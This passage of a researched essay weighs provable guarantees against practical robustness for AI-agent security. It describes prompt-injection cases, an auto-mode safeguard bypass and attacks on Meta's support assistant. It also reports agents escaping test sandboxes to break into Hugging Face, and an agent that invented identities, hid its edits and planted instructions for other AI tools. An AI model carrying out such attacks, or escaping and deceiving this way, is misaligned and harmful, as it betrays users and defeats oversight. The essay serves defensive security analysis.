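# Security standards for AI agents: provable guarantees or practical robustness

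## AI agents, prompt injection and the two standards

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it read outside content and act for a user, for example by searching the web, opening files, answering mail or running programs. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and it acts with its user's permissions, so a stranger can sometimes write text that makes the agent act against its user's interests. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. They disagree about how well an agent should resist such attacks before anyone relies on it. Some want a mathematical proof that the attack cannot succeed. Others would accept good evidence that it succeeds rarely and does little damage, much as employers accept that staff sometimes fall for fraudulent email.

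*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as one or more generative AI models combined with "scaffolding software", the code that lets the model use tools. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it, the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Some systems combine several such models, and organisations can run them with little or no human oversight. Hostile text that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent forward a file or pay an invoice.

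### One channel for instructions and data

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and predicts the next token from the sequence so far. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how everything goes into that one sequence, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and the web page that a tool has just fetched.

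Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned security professionals against expecting a similar cure for language models. A model has no built-in division between instruction and data, so prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the engineers' term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. Engineers can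 fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable.

Developers tag each stretch of text in the stream as system instructions, user message, model reasoning or tool output. They train the model to give system instructions priority over user messages and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. But the tags are part of the same stream, and the model has learned this ranking from training; no ordinary code enforces it. To test how well the training holds, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifiers could learn nothing else. Yet when the researchers applied them to injected text, the classifiers identified the role the text imitated, such as the user, instead of the role on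 its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, compares a model to a worker at a drive-through restaurant. A customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore earlier instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer will get the cheeseburger at most, because the worker knows who is speaking and what customers are entitled to ask for. A model has to infer both from the text. According to the essay, nobody yet knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel can be immune to prompt injection.

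### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the deception of people

Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads, written to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security writers often distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text where the system will later read it. David C's example of this is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. The direct form usually threatens the developer, whose rules a user wants to get round, while the indirect form threatens the user. People who worry about agents usually have the indirect form in mind. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "prompt injection" to mean hostile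 instructions in external content, as does the definition above.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its own safety rules, for instance to obtain directions for making a weapon. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has long complained that people confuse it with jailbreaking, including in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024). He says prompt injection works by "concatenating untrusted user input with a trusted prompt" (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*), so an attack that doesn't combine trusted and untrusted text isn't prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. Usage still varies, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification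 in a note on *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters for a security standard because they cause different failures. A jailbroken model produces something it should not produce for anyone. An agent under prompt injection often does something ordinary, such as sending a document, which is wrong only because nobody with the authority to order it did so. A filter for forbidden topics therefore does little to prevent such actions.

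People fall for attacks of this second sort too. An international standard, reproduced in the *social engineering* entry of SNIA, a data-storage industry body, defines social engineering as manipulating people into performing actions or divulging confidential information. Several definitions under NIST's *social engineering* entry are narrower and mention only the extraction of information, such as a password. The broader definition fits agents better, since an attacker may want a payment or a deletion rather than secrets. Phishing is the digital form of social engineering. One definition under NIST's *phishing* entry describes authentic-looking but bogus emails that request information or direct people to a fake website.

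The two kinds of attack have been growing more alike. OpenAI reports that the most effective injections it sees now resemble social engineering more than blunt commands to override earlier instructions. In 2025, outside researchers reported to the company an email written as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Its list of ordinary chores included extracting an employee's name and address and sending them to a supposed compliance system, with a statement that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to process such data. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's email thoroughly. OpenAI adds that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such messages, because a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to do so.

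### An office assistant and a claim of approval

An AI office assistant might be able to read its user's mail, look up employee records and send mail. The user works in personnel and has told it to deal with routine requests. One message asks for an employee's home address and bank details so that accounts can pay a travel refund, and mentions that the request "has been approved by the department head". *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), the source of that quoted claim, uses an email about a travel refund to argue that prompt injection involves more than commands hidden in data.

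If the department head did approve the request, the assistant should look up the record and reply, because the user delegated that work to it and refusing would leave an employee waiting for money. If the department head has never heard of the request, the same two tool calls give an employee's private details to a stranger. The message can be identical in both cases, with no hidden text and no order to ignore anything. Whether its claim is true depends on something that happened outside the mailbox.

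Such a message contains few signs of an attack for software to detect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails and tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, on them. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant had authority to act or was neutral. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59. The classifiers received only the emails and no information about what the user had authorised, which made the test hard but reflected how a filter on incoming mail works.

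An assistant that ignores every claim of approval sent by email blocks honest colleagues as well as liars. To tell them apart, it needs evidence beyond the claim itself, such as a cryptographic signature that shows who sent the message, an entry in the company's approvals system, or confirmation from the user. Each of these checks has drawbacks and covers only some of the claims a stranger might make.

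### The two standards

Before a company connects such an assistant to its personnel records, it has to decide what would count as secure enough.

One standard is a provable guarantee, a mathematical proof that a system keeps a stated property *P* under every attack in a stated class *A*. A single attack in *A* that breaks *P* refutes the guarantee. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside *A*, so its usefulness depends heavily on how *A* is defined.

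Dongol (2026) states this standard most clearly in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, asking for a criterion that covers every behaviour of a worst-case language model within a stated threat model and that can be checked by proof. Benchmarks of known attacks cannot provide this, because they cannot show that no attack succeeds.

It is possible to prove security properties of a system even when it contains an unpredictable model, as one of Dongol's small examples shows. An agent has to look up its user's account number, read an email and write a summary of it. It also has a tool for fetching web pages. A hostile email can lead the model to fetch an address that contains the account number, which reveals the number to whoever runs the site. In the secure version, a monitor made of ordinary code outside the model withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content.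 The model may still follow the hostile instruction, but the call will not run, so the proof does not depend on the model recognising the attack. This agent can still do its job because summaries require no fetching. But the office assistant could never reply to a message if it lost the ability to send mail as soon as it opened one.

The other standard is practical robustness, which means resistance to attack as shown by tests and use, without proof. It requires that attacks succeed rarely enough and do little enough harm when they succeed. How often they succeed is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. If attackers make *n* attempts in a year, a fraction *s* of them succeed, and each success causes average harm *h*, the expected harm for the year is *n* × *s* × *h*. Attackers choose *n*,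 and even at a 1% success rate, ten thousand attempts would produce about a hundred breaches. The developer can reduce *s* by making the model harder to manipulate, or *h* by limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

OpenAI explains the second approach with the example of a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software caps the refunds. The example also suggests one possible standard for "enough" security, which is that an agent does no worse than a person in the same job under the same attack.

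A company can use both standards in one system. It might require proof that bank details never leave the firm without a recorded approval, but settle for resistance to prompt injection, as measured in tests, where the worst outcome is a foolish reply.

### What a standard has to specify

Neither standard means much until it specifies the required property, the threat model, the acceptable evidence, and the consequences of failure.

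Choosing the property to prove is harder than it looks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities and security firms, does not count a forbidden action as a violation if a control blocks it in time. By that definition, an attack can take over the model completely while the system stays secure. Dongol's property covers leaks but not attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, so proving it would not show the company whether a stranger could get the assistant to send insulting mail to the whole staff.

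The threat model covers what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker can see, do and try. For the office assistant, one assumption might be that outsiders can send any text they like but cannot alter the approvals system. The evidence may be a proof, a test result or a record of use. The last part, what follows from failure, often goes unstated. David C gives one version, that prompt injection will leave a residual risk, the risk that remains after all defences are in place, and that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

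For the office assistant, the two standards might read as follows.

| Part | Provable guarantee | Practical robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Property required | No employee record goes to an outside address without a matching entry in the approvals system | Outsiders seldom obtain a record, and no single success exposes more than a few |
| Threat model | Outsiders can send any text by mail, and cannot alter the approvals system or the code that consults it | The same, with a stated number of attempts and stated knowledge of the defences |
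| Evidence accepted | A proof that covers every message and every response of the model, and a check that the running system matches the proof's assumptions | Success rates from tests by capable attackers, and incident records from use |
| What follows from failure | The assistant does not get access to records until the proof goes through | The company narrows or withdraws access once losses pass a set level |

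Dongol works towards provable guarantees. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leans the same way, treating the model as an untrusted component and calling for guarantees enforced by controls outside it. In August 2026, Willison preferred an automatic safeguard in one of Anthropic's products to constant requests for human approval, but objected to the 11% of cases in which it would not have stopped a dangerous action. OpenAI leans towards practical robustness with limits on the damage. Anthropic, in an engineering post of May 2026, combines layers of defence with a hard boundary around the environment where the agent runs. David C expects no cure for prompt injection and puts most weight on deterministic controls, which are limits that ordinary code enforces whatever the model decides. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that any fixed policy can stop every false claim without also blocking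 some true ones.

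## What counts as subversion, and what a threat model must state

Before anyone can prove or test that an agent is secure, they have to define failure. For an agent that reads strangers' text, the central failure is subversion, which has three conditions: the agent carries out an action before any control blocks it, the action falls outside what the user authorised, and someone without authority over the action deliberately causes it. The "user" is the person or organisation whose authority the agent exercises, who is not always the person typing. If an agent makes a wrong payment because a legitimate web page lists an out-of-date account number, that is an accident rather than subversion, because nobody caused it deliberately.

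The definition covers more than prompt injection because it does not require instructions or hidden text. Several incidents from 2026 show why the difference matters.

### Hidden instructions and false claims

An agent that obeys a hidden instruction has clearly been subverted. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes a flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When a user asked only for a summary of recent mail, text in one message could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form an attacker controlled.

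Following instructions found in outside content is often harmless. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent that is asked to summarise a bug tracker entry, finds that the entry depends on another one, and summarises both. They distinguish this from a harmful injection by where the new input came from and how far it changes the task. A standard that forbade agents to act on anything they read would rule out much of what people want agents to do.

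False claims are harder to classify. In the travel-refund example, the lookup and reply are subversion if the department head never approved the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can corrupt the values an agent passes to its tools even when the agent ignores every outside instruction. Suppose the user tells the assistant to pay a supplier, and a forged invoice provides the account number. The assistant obeys only its user, but the money goes to someone the user never authorised it to pay.

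The definition excludes some deception. If a shopping agent has permission to choose a kettle for under $50, and fake reviews lead it to a bad one, the seller has cheated the user but the agent has stayed within its authority. In the refund and invoice cases, by contrast, whether the agent has been subverted depends on who is asking, for what purpose and with whose approval. Privacy theorists study this kind of dependence as contextual integrity.

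A proof can refer only to facts that the system records. If a dishonest manager enters a false approval in the approvals system, a proof that relies on those entries still holds, even though the record goes to the wrong person.

### Harm without an instruction

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In this mode a separate model reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the task. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Rehberger got the agent to download files, one of which ran unnoticed when the agent executed otherwise ordinary code. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

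A commenter objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack". It is still subversion, because the attacker planted the code that ran, and the user had authorised work on a program but not that code.

If a standard only requires models to ignore injected instructions, an agent can meet it while giving an attacker control of the machine. Earlier that month Anthropic had published an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which Willison also discusses. Across 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, including Opus 5, the model in Rehberger's attack. Both results can be true because a test of injected instructions need not cover the route Rehberger used. Rehberger advised running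 such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access, and keeping passwords and keys where the agents can't access them. These measures limit the damage whichever route the attacker takes.

### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta announced that its AI support assistant would be able to reset passwords and perform other account maintenance on Facebook and Instagram. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that attackers then took over well-known Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House account, by asking the assistant to attach a new email address to them. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) puts the total at 20,225 people, citing Meta's filing with the state of Maine. Willison thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a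 support bot to a process that could transfer an account in a single conversation.

By Meta's own explanation, this was subversion, although the attackers had no need to trick the model. In the notice, which Gizmodo quotes, Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in separate code meant the system did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta had authorised the assistant to change addresses for account holders, and the attackers were not account holders. If Meta had decided that anybody could change the address on any account, the assistant would have been acting within its authority, and the fault would have been in Meta's policy.

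The distinction makes no difference to the people who lost their accounts, but it changes what a standard has to examine. A test of how well the model resists manipulation could overlook a missing check elsewhere in the system, and so could a proof that assumed the checking code worked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy expresses what people wanted, and that verifying this remains an open problem. Gizmodo reports that the attack appears to have worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication, a safeguard that does not depend on the assistant's judgement.

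### Attacks that no outsider directed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks in environments meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find solutions to the test. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, attacked real systems because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the fictional target's name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. All these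 models ran with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

These incidents were not subversion, because no outsider steered the models. NIST's notice in the Federal Register (2026) similarly separates attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and models that nobody has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens security, for example because they pursue the wrong objective.

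A standard that covers only subversion would therefore leave out these break-ins. An agent could resist every injection in a test and still attack a stranger's server to finish its task, so its attack success rate would not measure this danger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* avoids this gap by treating any prohibited action as a violation, whatever caused it. Under that definition, the controls must withstand the model as well as outsiders. OpenAI's isolated test environments could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet, and they also used the server as a message board. A threat model in which only outsiders attack could easily have treated the server as safe.

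OpenAI reports that one agent had paused over whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems when another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority to approve the break-in. If other agents can count as outsiders, this part of the incident comes close to subversion. A company that lets agents exchange messages has to decide whether to treat those messages as untrusted content.

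### The parts of a threat model

A threat model makes such decisions explicit. The table applies its parts to the office assistant.

| Part | What it specifies | Possible entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the defender wants to protect | Employee records, the user's mailbox, and the power to send mail in the user's name |
| Entry points | Every route by which outside content can reach the agent | Mail, attachments, web pages, text that job applicants type into forms, and messages from other agents |
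| Attacker's goal | The results that count as a breach | Obtaining bank details, redirecting a refund, deleting mail, or sending insults to staff |
| Trusted parts | Components that the security claim assumes work correctly | The approvals system and the code that consults it |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the defences | The product's documentation and standard rules, but not the company's own settings |
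| Tries | How many attempts the attacker can make | Thousands of emails, from many addresses |
| Rehearsal | Whether the attacker can practise on a copy | Yes, on the same product with an invented mailbox |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a general threat model. The attacker controls some of the web pages, documents or tool outputs that the agent reads, and needs no access to the AI model's internals. The paper treats the operating system, the sandbox, the security policy and the reference monitor (the code that permits or rejects each action) as trusted. It treats the AI model as untrusted, and generally the tools as well.

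Whether a defence works can depend on what attackers know about it. Anthropic restricted the tool that Claude's chat assistant used to open web pages, so that an attacker could not make it send private data inside a made-up web address. But the tool could still follow links on pages it had opened. Willison recounts that Ayush Paul learned a user's name, home city and employer through a website he built, where the assistant spelled out the information by following one link after another. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Claude Code's users can print the default rules that auto mode applies, so a threat model for that product should assume that attackers have read them.

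The number of attempts affects how strong the evidence from a test is. In a public challenge that Willison describes, about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant run by Fernando Irarrázaval, trying to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. That is good evidence that the assistant could resist those people's emails, but Willison warned that it gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

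Repeated attempts can also be conspicuous. In the challenge, so many emails arrived that Google suspended the account. An attacker can avoid this by rehearsing on a copy. They can buy the same product, set up their own mailbox, test many messages in private and send the company only the one that worked. The copy will not contain the company's private instructions, records or approvals, so a rehearsed attack may still fail. But the more a company relies on the product's standard settings, the more closely a rehearsal resembles the real attack.

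### Confused deputies

A threat model describes the attacker. Security engineers also have ways of spotting designs that an attacker could exploit. One comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information. The compiler was running with two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use when writing a file.

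Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free from confused deputy attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

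The office assistant is in the compiler's position. A stranger has permission to send it mail, and its user has permission to read employee records. If the assistant looks up a record because the stranger asked, it uses the user's permission for the stranger. Under Hardy's scheme, the stranger's email would carry no capability for the record, so the lookup would fail. But the user wants the assistant to use this permission when colleagues make genuine requests. The approvals system would have to issue a capability for each request, so somebody would have to approve each one.

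### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from ordinary software security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both. Engineers list the sources and sinks, trace the paths between them, and put a control on each dangerous path. In ChatGPT, one control tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it detects this, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

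For the office assistant, incoming mail is an obvious source and outgoing mail an obvious sink. A list of sinks also has to include what other software does with the agent's output, which is easier to miss. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, let the agent send mail without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. Willison describes how those messages could contain images from outside websites, so that opening a message triggered a request that could carry data to an attacker.

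*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simpler test for people who combine tools themselves. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, an attacker can easily steal data from it. The office assistant has all three. The company could remove its access to personnel records, but the mailbox would still hold private data. It could let the assistant read only verified internal mail, but then requests from outside would go unanswered. Or it could stop the assistant from sending anything out of the company.

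Willison thinks the last of these usually reduces the agent's usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes a similar approach, limiting outgoing network requests with fixed rules. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out.

The trifecta is a test for data theft and covers few other harms. Tymshare lost its billing file even though no information leaked. An assistant that can't communicate externally could still delete a mailbox or change the account number on an employee's record. Meta's Rule of Two, a later proposal, extends the idea to cover changing things as well as sending data. Source-sink analysis can also handle such cases if the engineer counts deletion and editing as sinks.

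### Random failure and deliberate search

People often judge software by how often it fails in normal use. That is a reasonable measure for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, but not when someone is looking for ways to make the software fail.

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the assistant does something unauthorised after reading message *x*. Its average error rate is the mean of *f* over the messages that normally arrive. An attacker chooses the message, so the company also needs to know the highest value of *f* among the messages an attacker could find. The two numbers can differ greatly. If the assistant fails 80% of the time on one message in a million and never on any other, its average error rate is below one in a million, but an attacker who finds the bad message succeeds 80% of the time and can send it again.

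Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, since attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. They compare it with a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as code, and ask readers to imagine a defence built on a version that worked only some of the time. Willison similarly objects to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, calling 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. A success rate averaged over a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness, because a real attacker can look for an attack that is not on the list.

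How thoroughly attackers can search depends on the resources each attempt requires, and AI is reducing them. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune in November that Anthropic had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further malicious operations between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and fraud.

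In the most serious case in AISI's tests, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted instructions for other AI coding tools to find. If one of those tools had followed them, its user would have been the victim of subversion by another AI agent. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

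In Irarrázaval's challenge, running the assistant through 6,000 hostile emails cost about $500, or eight cents an email. An attacker would probably pay no more than that to have a model write them. A company therefore cannot count on the cost of writing messages to keep the number of attempts low. If its security case depends on a limit, it has to impose one itself, for instance by capping how many messages from unknown senders the assistant will process in a day.

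## What a security proof does and does not establish

"Provably secure" always means that a stated property holds in a stated model under stated assumptions. A proof that the office assistant never releases a record without an approval would apply to a mathematical description of the assistant. Someone would still have to inspect and test the running program to check that it matches the description.

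*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the fine print of formal proofs, lists three things people might mean by a secure system. The system might withstand the attacks people actually carry out over some period, every possible attack, or every attack open to an adversary with specified computing power and a specified view of the system. Proofs can establish security against a specified adversary, but non-experts often take them to cover every possible attack. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4, an operating-system kernel known for its proofs, alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The project's own website explains why its proofs do not support such claims.

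Part of the confusion is that at least four quite different kinds of result go by the name of proof.

### Cryptographic reductions

In cryptography, a security proof is usually a reduction. The cryptographer assumes that some mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, is too hard to solve, and shows that anyone who could break the system could use the same method to solve the problem. The proof does not show that the problem is hard. The evidence for that is mostly that many people have tried to solve it and failed.

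Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into a description of the protocol, a definition of the adversary, a list of assumptions, and the argument that connects them. One of their examples is Full Domain Hash, a simple digital signature scheme. The signer knows a secret way to reverse a function *f* that anybody can compute. To sign a message, the signer turns it into a number with a hash function and applies the reverse of *f*. The proof for the version based on RSA, a widely used encryption method, shows that an adversary who can forge a signature in time *t* after obtaining *q* genuine ones could also reverse *f* without the secret in time of about *t* × *q*. The proof assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

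If reversing *f* takes at least time *T*, the proof guarantees that forging a signature takes at least about *T*/*q*, where *q* is the number of signatures the adversary can collect. Suppose *T* is 2¹⁰⁰ steps and *q* is 2³⁰, roughly a billion. The proof guarantees only that a forgery takes at least about 2⁷⁰ steps, roughly a billion times fewer than reversing *f*. Cryptographers call this factor a tightness gap, and Koblitz and Menezes complain that some proofs guarantee nothing useful at the key sizes people use because their gaps are so large.

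### Verified code

Formal verification applies to a program rather than a protocol. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program should do, then prove that the code meets it for every input, using software to check each step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel that controls how all other programs on a computer use its memory and hardware. The proof covers the kernel's C code and, on some processors, the machine code that the computer runs. In the configurations the proof covers, seL4 is free of whole classes of common errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

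seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines that start the system up. It also assumes that the hardware works as modelled, and that devices able to write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved. Murray and van Oorschot quote Klein, one of the kernel's developers, who explained in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so that reviewers could concentrate on what remained.

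An office assistant running on the seL4 kernel could still email the payroll to a stranger. The kernel can stop the assistant from reading files without permission, but the assistant has permission to read the payroll.

### Non-interference

Non-interference comes closer to what people want from an agent. It is a property rather than a method of proof, and it has separate forms for secrecy and integrity.

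For secrecy, let *s* be the secret data, *u* everything else that goes into the system, including any messages from the attacker, and *O*(*s*, *u*) everything the attacker can observe. The system has non-interference if

*O*(*s*, *u*) = *O*(*s*′, *u*) for all *s*, *s*′ and *u*.

In words, changing only the secrets never changes what the attacker sees. For integrity, let *t* be the trusted input, *u* the untrusted input, and *A*(*t*, *u*) the actions that need protection. The condition becomes

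*A*(*t*, *u*) = *A*(*t*, *u*′) for all *t*, *u* and *u*′,

so that nothing a stranger writes can affect those actions. If a system makes random choices, as language models usually do, the definition has to compare runs with the same random choices, or compare the probabilities of each outcome.

Suppose an assistant pays every invoice in the approvals system at noon, in order of date, and never reads its email. Its payments satisfy the integrity condition. If a supplier's email can move an approved invoice to the front of the queue, the payments violate the condition, even though each one is legitimate. The condition compares pairs of runs, so a tester who watches a single run and sees nothing wrong has not shown that it holds.

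Engineers have proved non-interference for real software. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the seL4 kernel originated, announced such a proof for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The proof does not cover timing channels, through which an attacker learns secrets from how long operations take.

Non-interference is often too strict for agents. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability, whoever sends them. The user wants this, but the replies depend on private data, so the assistant violates non-interference. A policy could list what the assistant may release, but someone has to write one for each task. Dongol instead asks whether an injection can reveal anything that the agent would not have revealed if its model never obeyed untrusted text.

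### Certified robustness

The other three kinds of proof establish little about how a neural network will respond to a hostile input, but certified robustness covers small changes to an input. An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. A certificate guarantees that no alteration below a certain size will change the label.

A landmark method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm mathematical footing. Instead of classifying the picture once, the system adds random noise to it many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the probability of the most common label and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change under any alteration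 smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. With only two possible labels, this simplifies to *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*A). The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If σ = 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat" and the rest "dog", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64. An alteration of that size can change one colour value by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each. The label holds because a small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier consistent with the 90% figure. For that classifier, an alteration of size 0.5 lowers the share of "cat" only to 61%,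 and one of size *R* lowers it to 50%.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave correct, certified labels to 49% of pictures and correctly labeled 67% when nobody attacked it. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

For images, a small difference in pixels is a reasonable proxy for looking the same to a person. Text has no good equivalent measure. Adding the word "not" to an email barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. An assistant certified never to change its response when a few words change would have to treat "approved" and "not approved" alike. In the travel-refund example, the honest and dishonest emails may be identical.

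A second difficulty is that a stranger who emails the assistant writes the whole message, whereas the attacker in the picture case must stay close to an unaltered picture. The email has no original to measure changes against, so even a certificate against any change of ten words would not cover most of what the stranger could send.

### Why a confidence bound is not a proof of immunity

Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues' smoothing method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies of the input. The certificate therefore holds only with a high probability that the user chooses in advance. This is sound because the defender draws the noise from the same distribution the theorem assumes.

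A test of an agent can also produce a confidence bound, for example that its attack success rate is very probably below 1%. The bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, but real attackers search for attacks that work. Murray and van Oorschot make a similar point about fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to find errors. Fuzzing supports the conclusion that a program is free of the errors being tested for only if every state the program enters in use was also reached during the test, which is extremely unlikely for any substantial program.

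### KRACK: two proofs and a gap between them

Proofs fail in their own way. In several well-known cases attackers or testers defeated a system without anybody finding a mistake in the proof.

In 2017, the WPA2 security protocol protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point (the device that runs the network) to agree on a secret key. In 2005 researchers proved that this key stays secret even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Others proved that the encryption is secure as long as it never uses the same packet number twice with one key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) noted that apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the four-message exchange in over a decade.

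Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found an attack, known as KRACK. The attacker blocks the laptop's reply to the third message. When the access point receives no reply, it sends the message again, and the laptop installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter to zero. The laptop then encrypts new data with packet numbers it has already used, so an attacker who can guess the content of one packet can work out the content of another.

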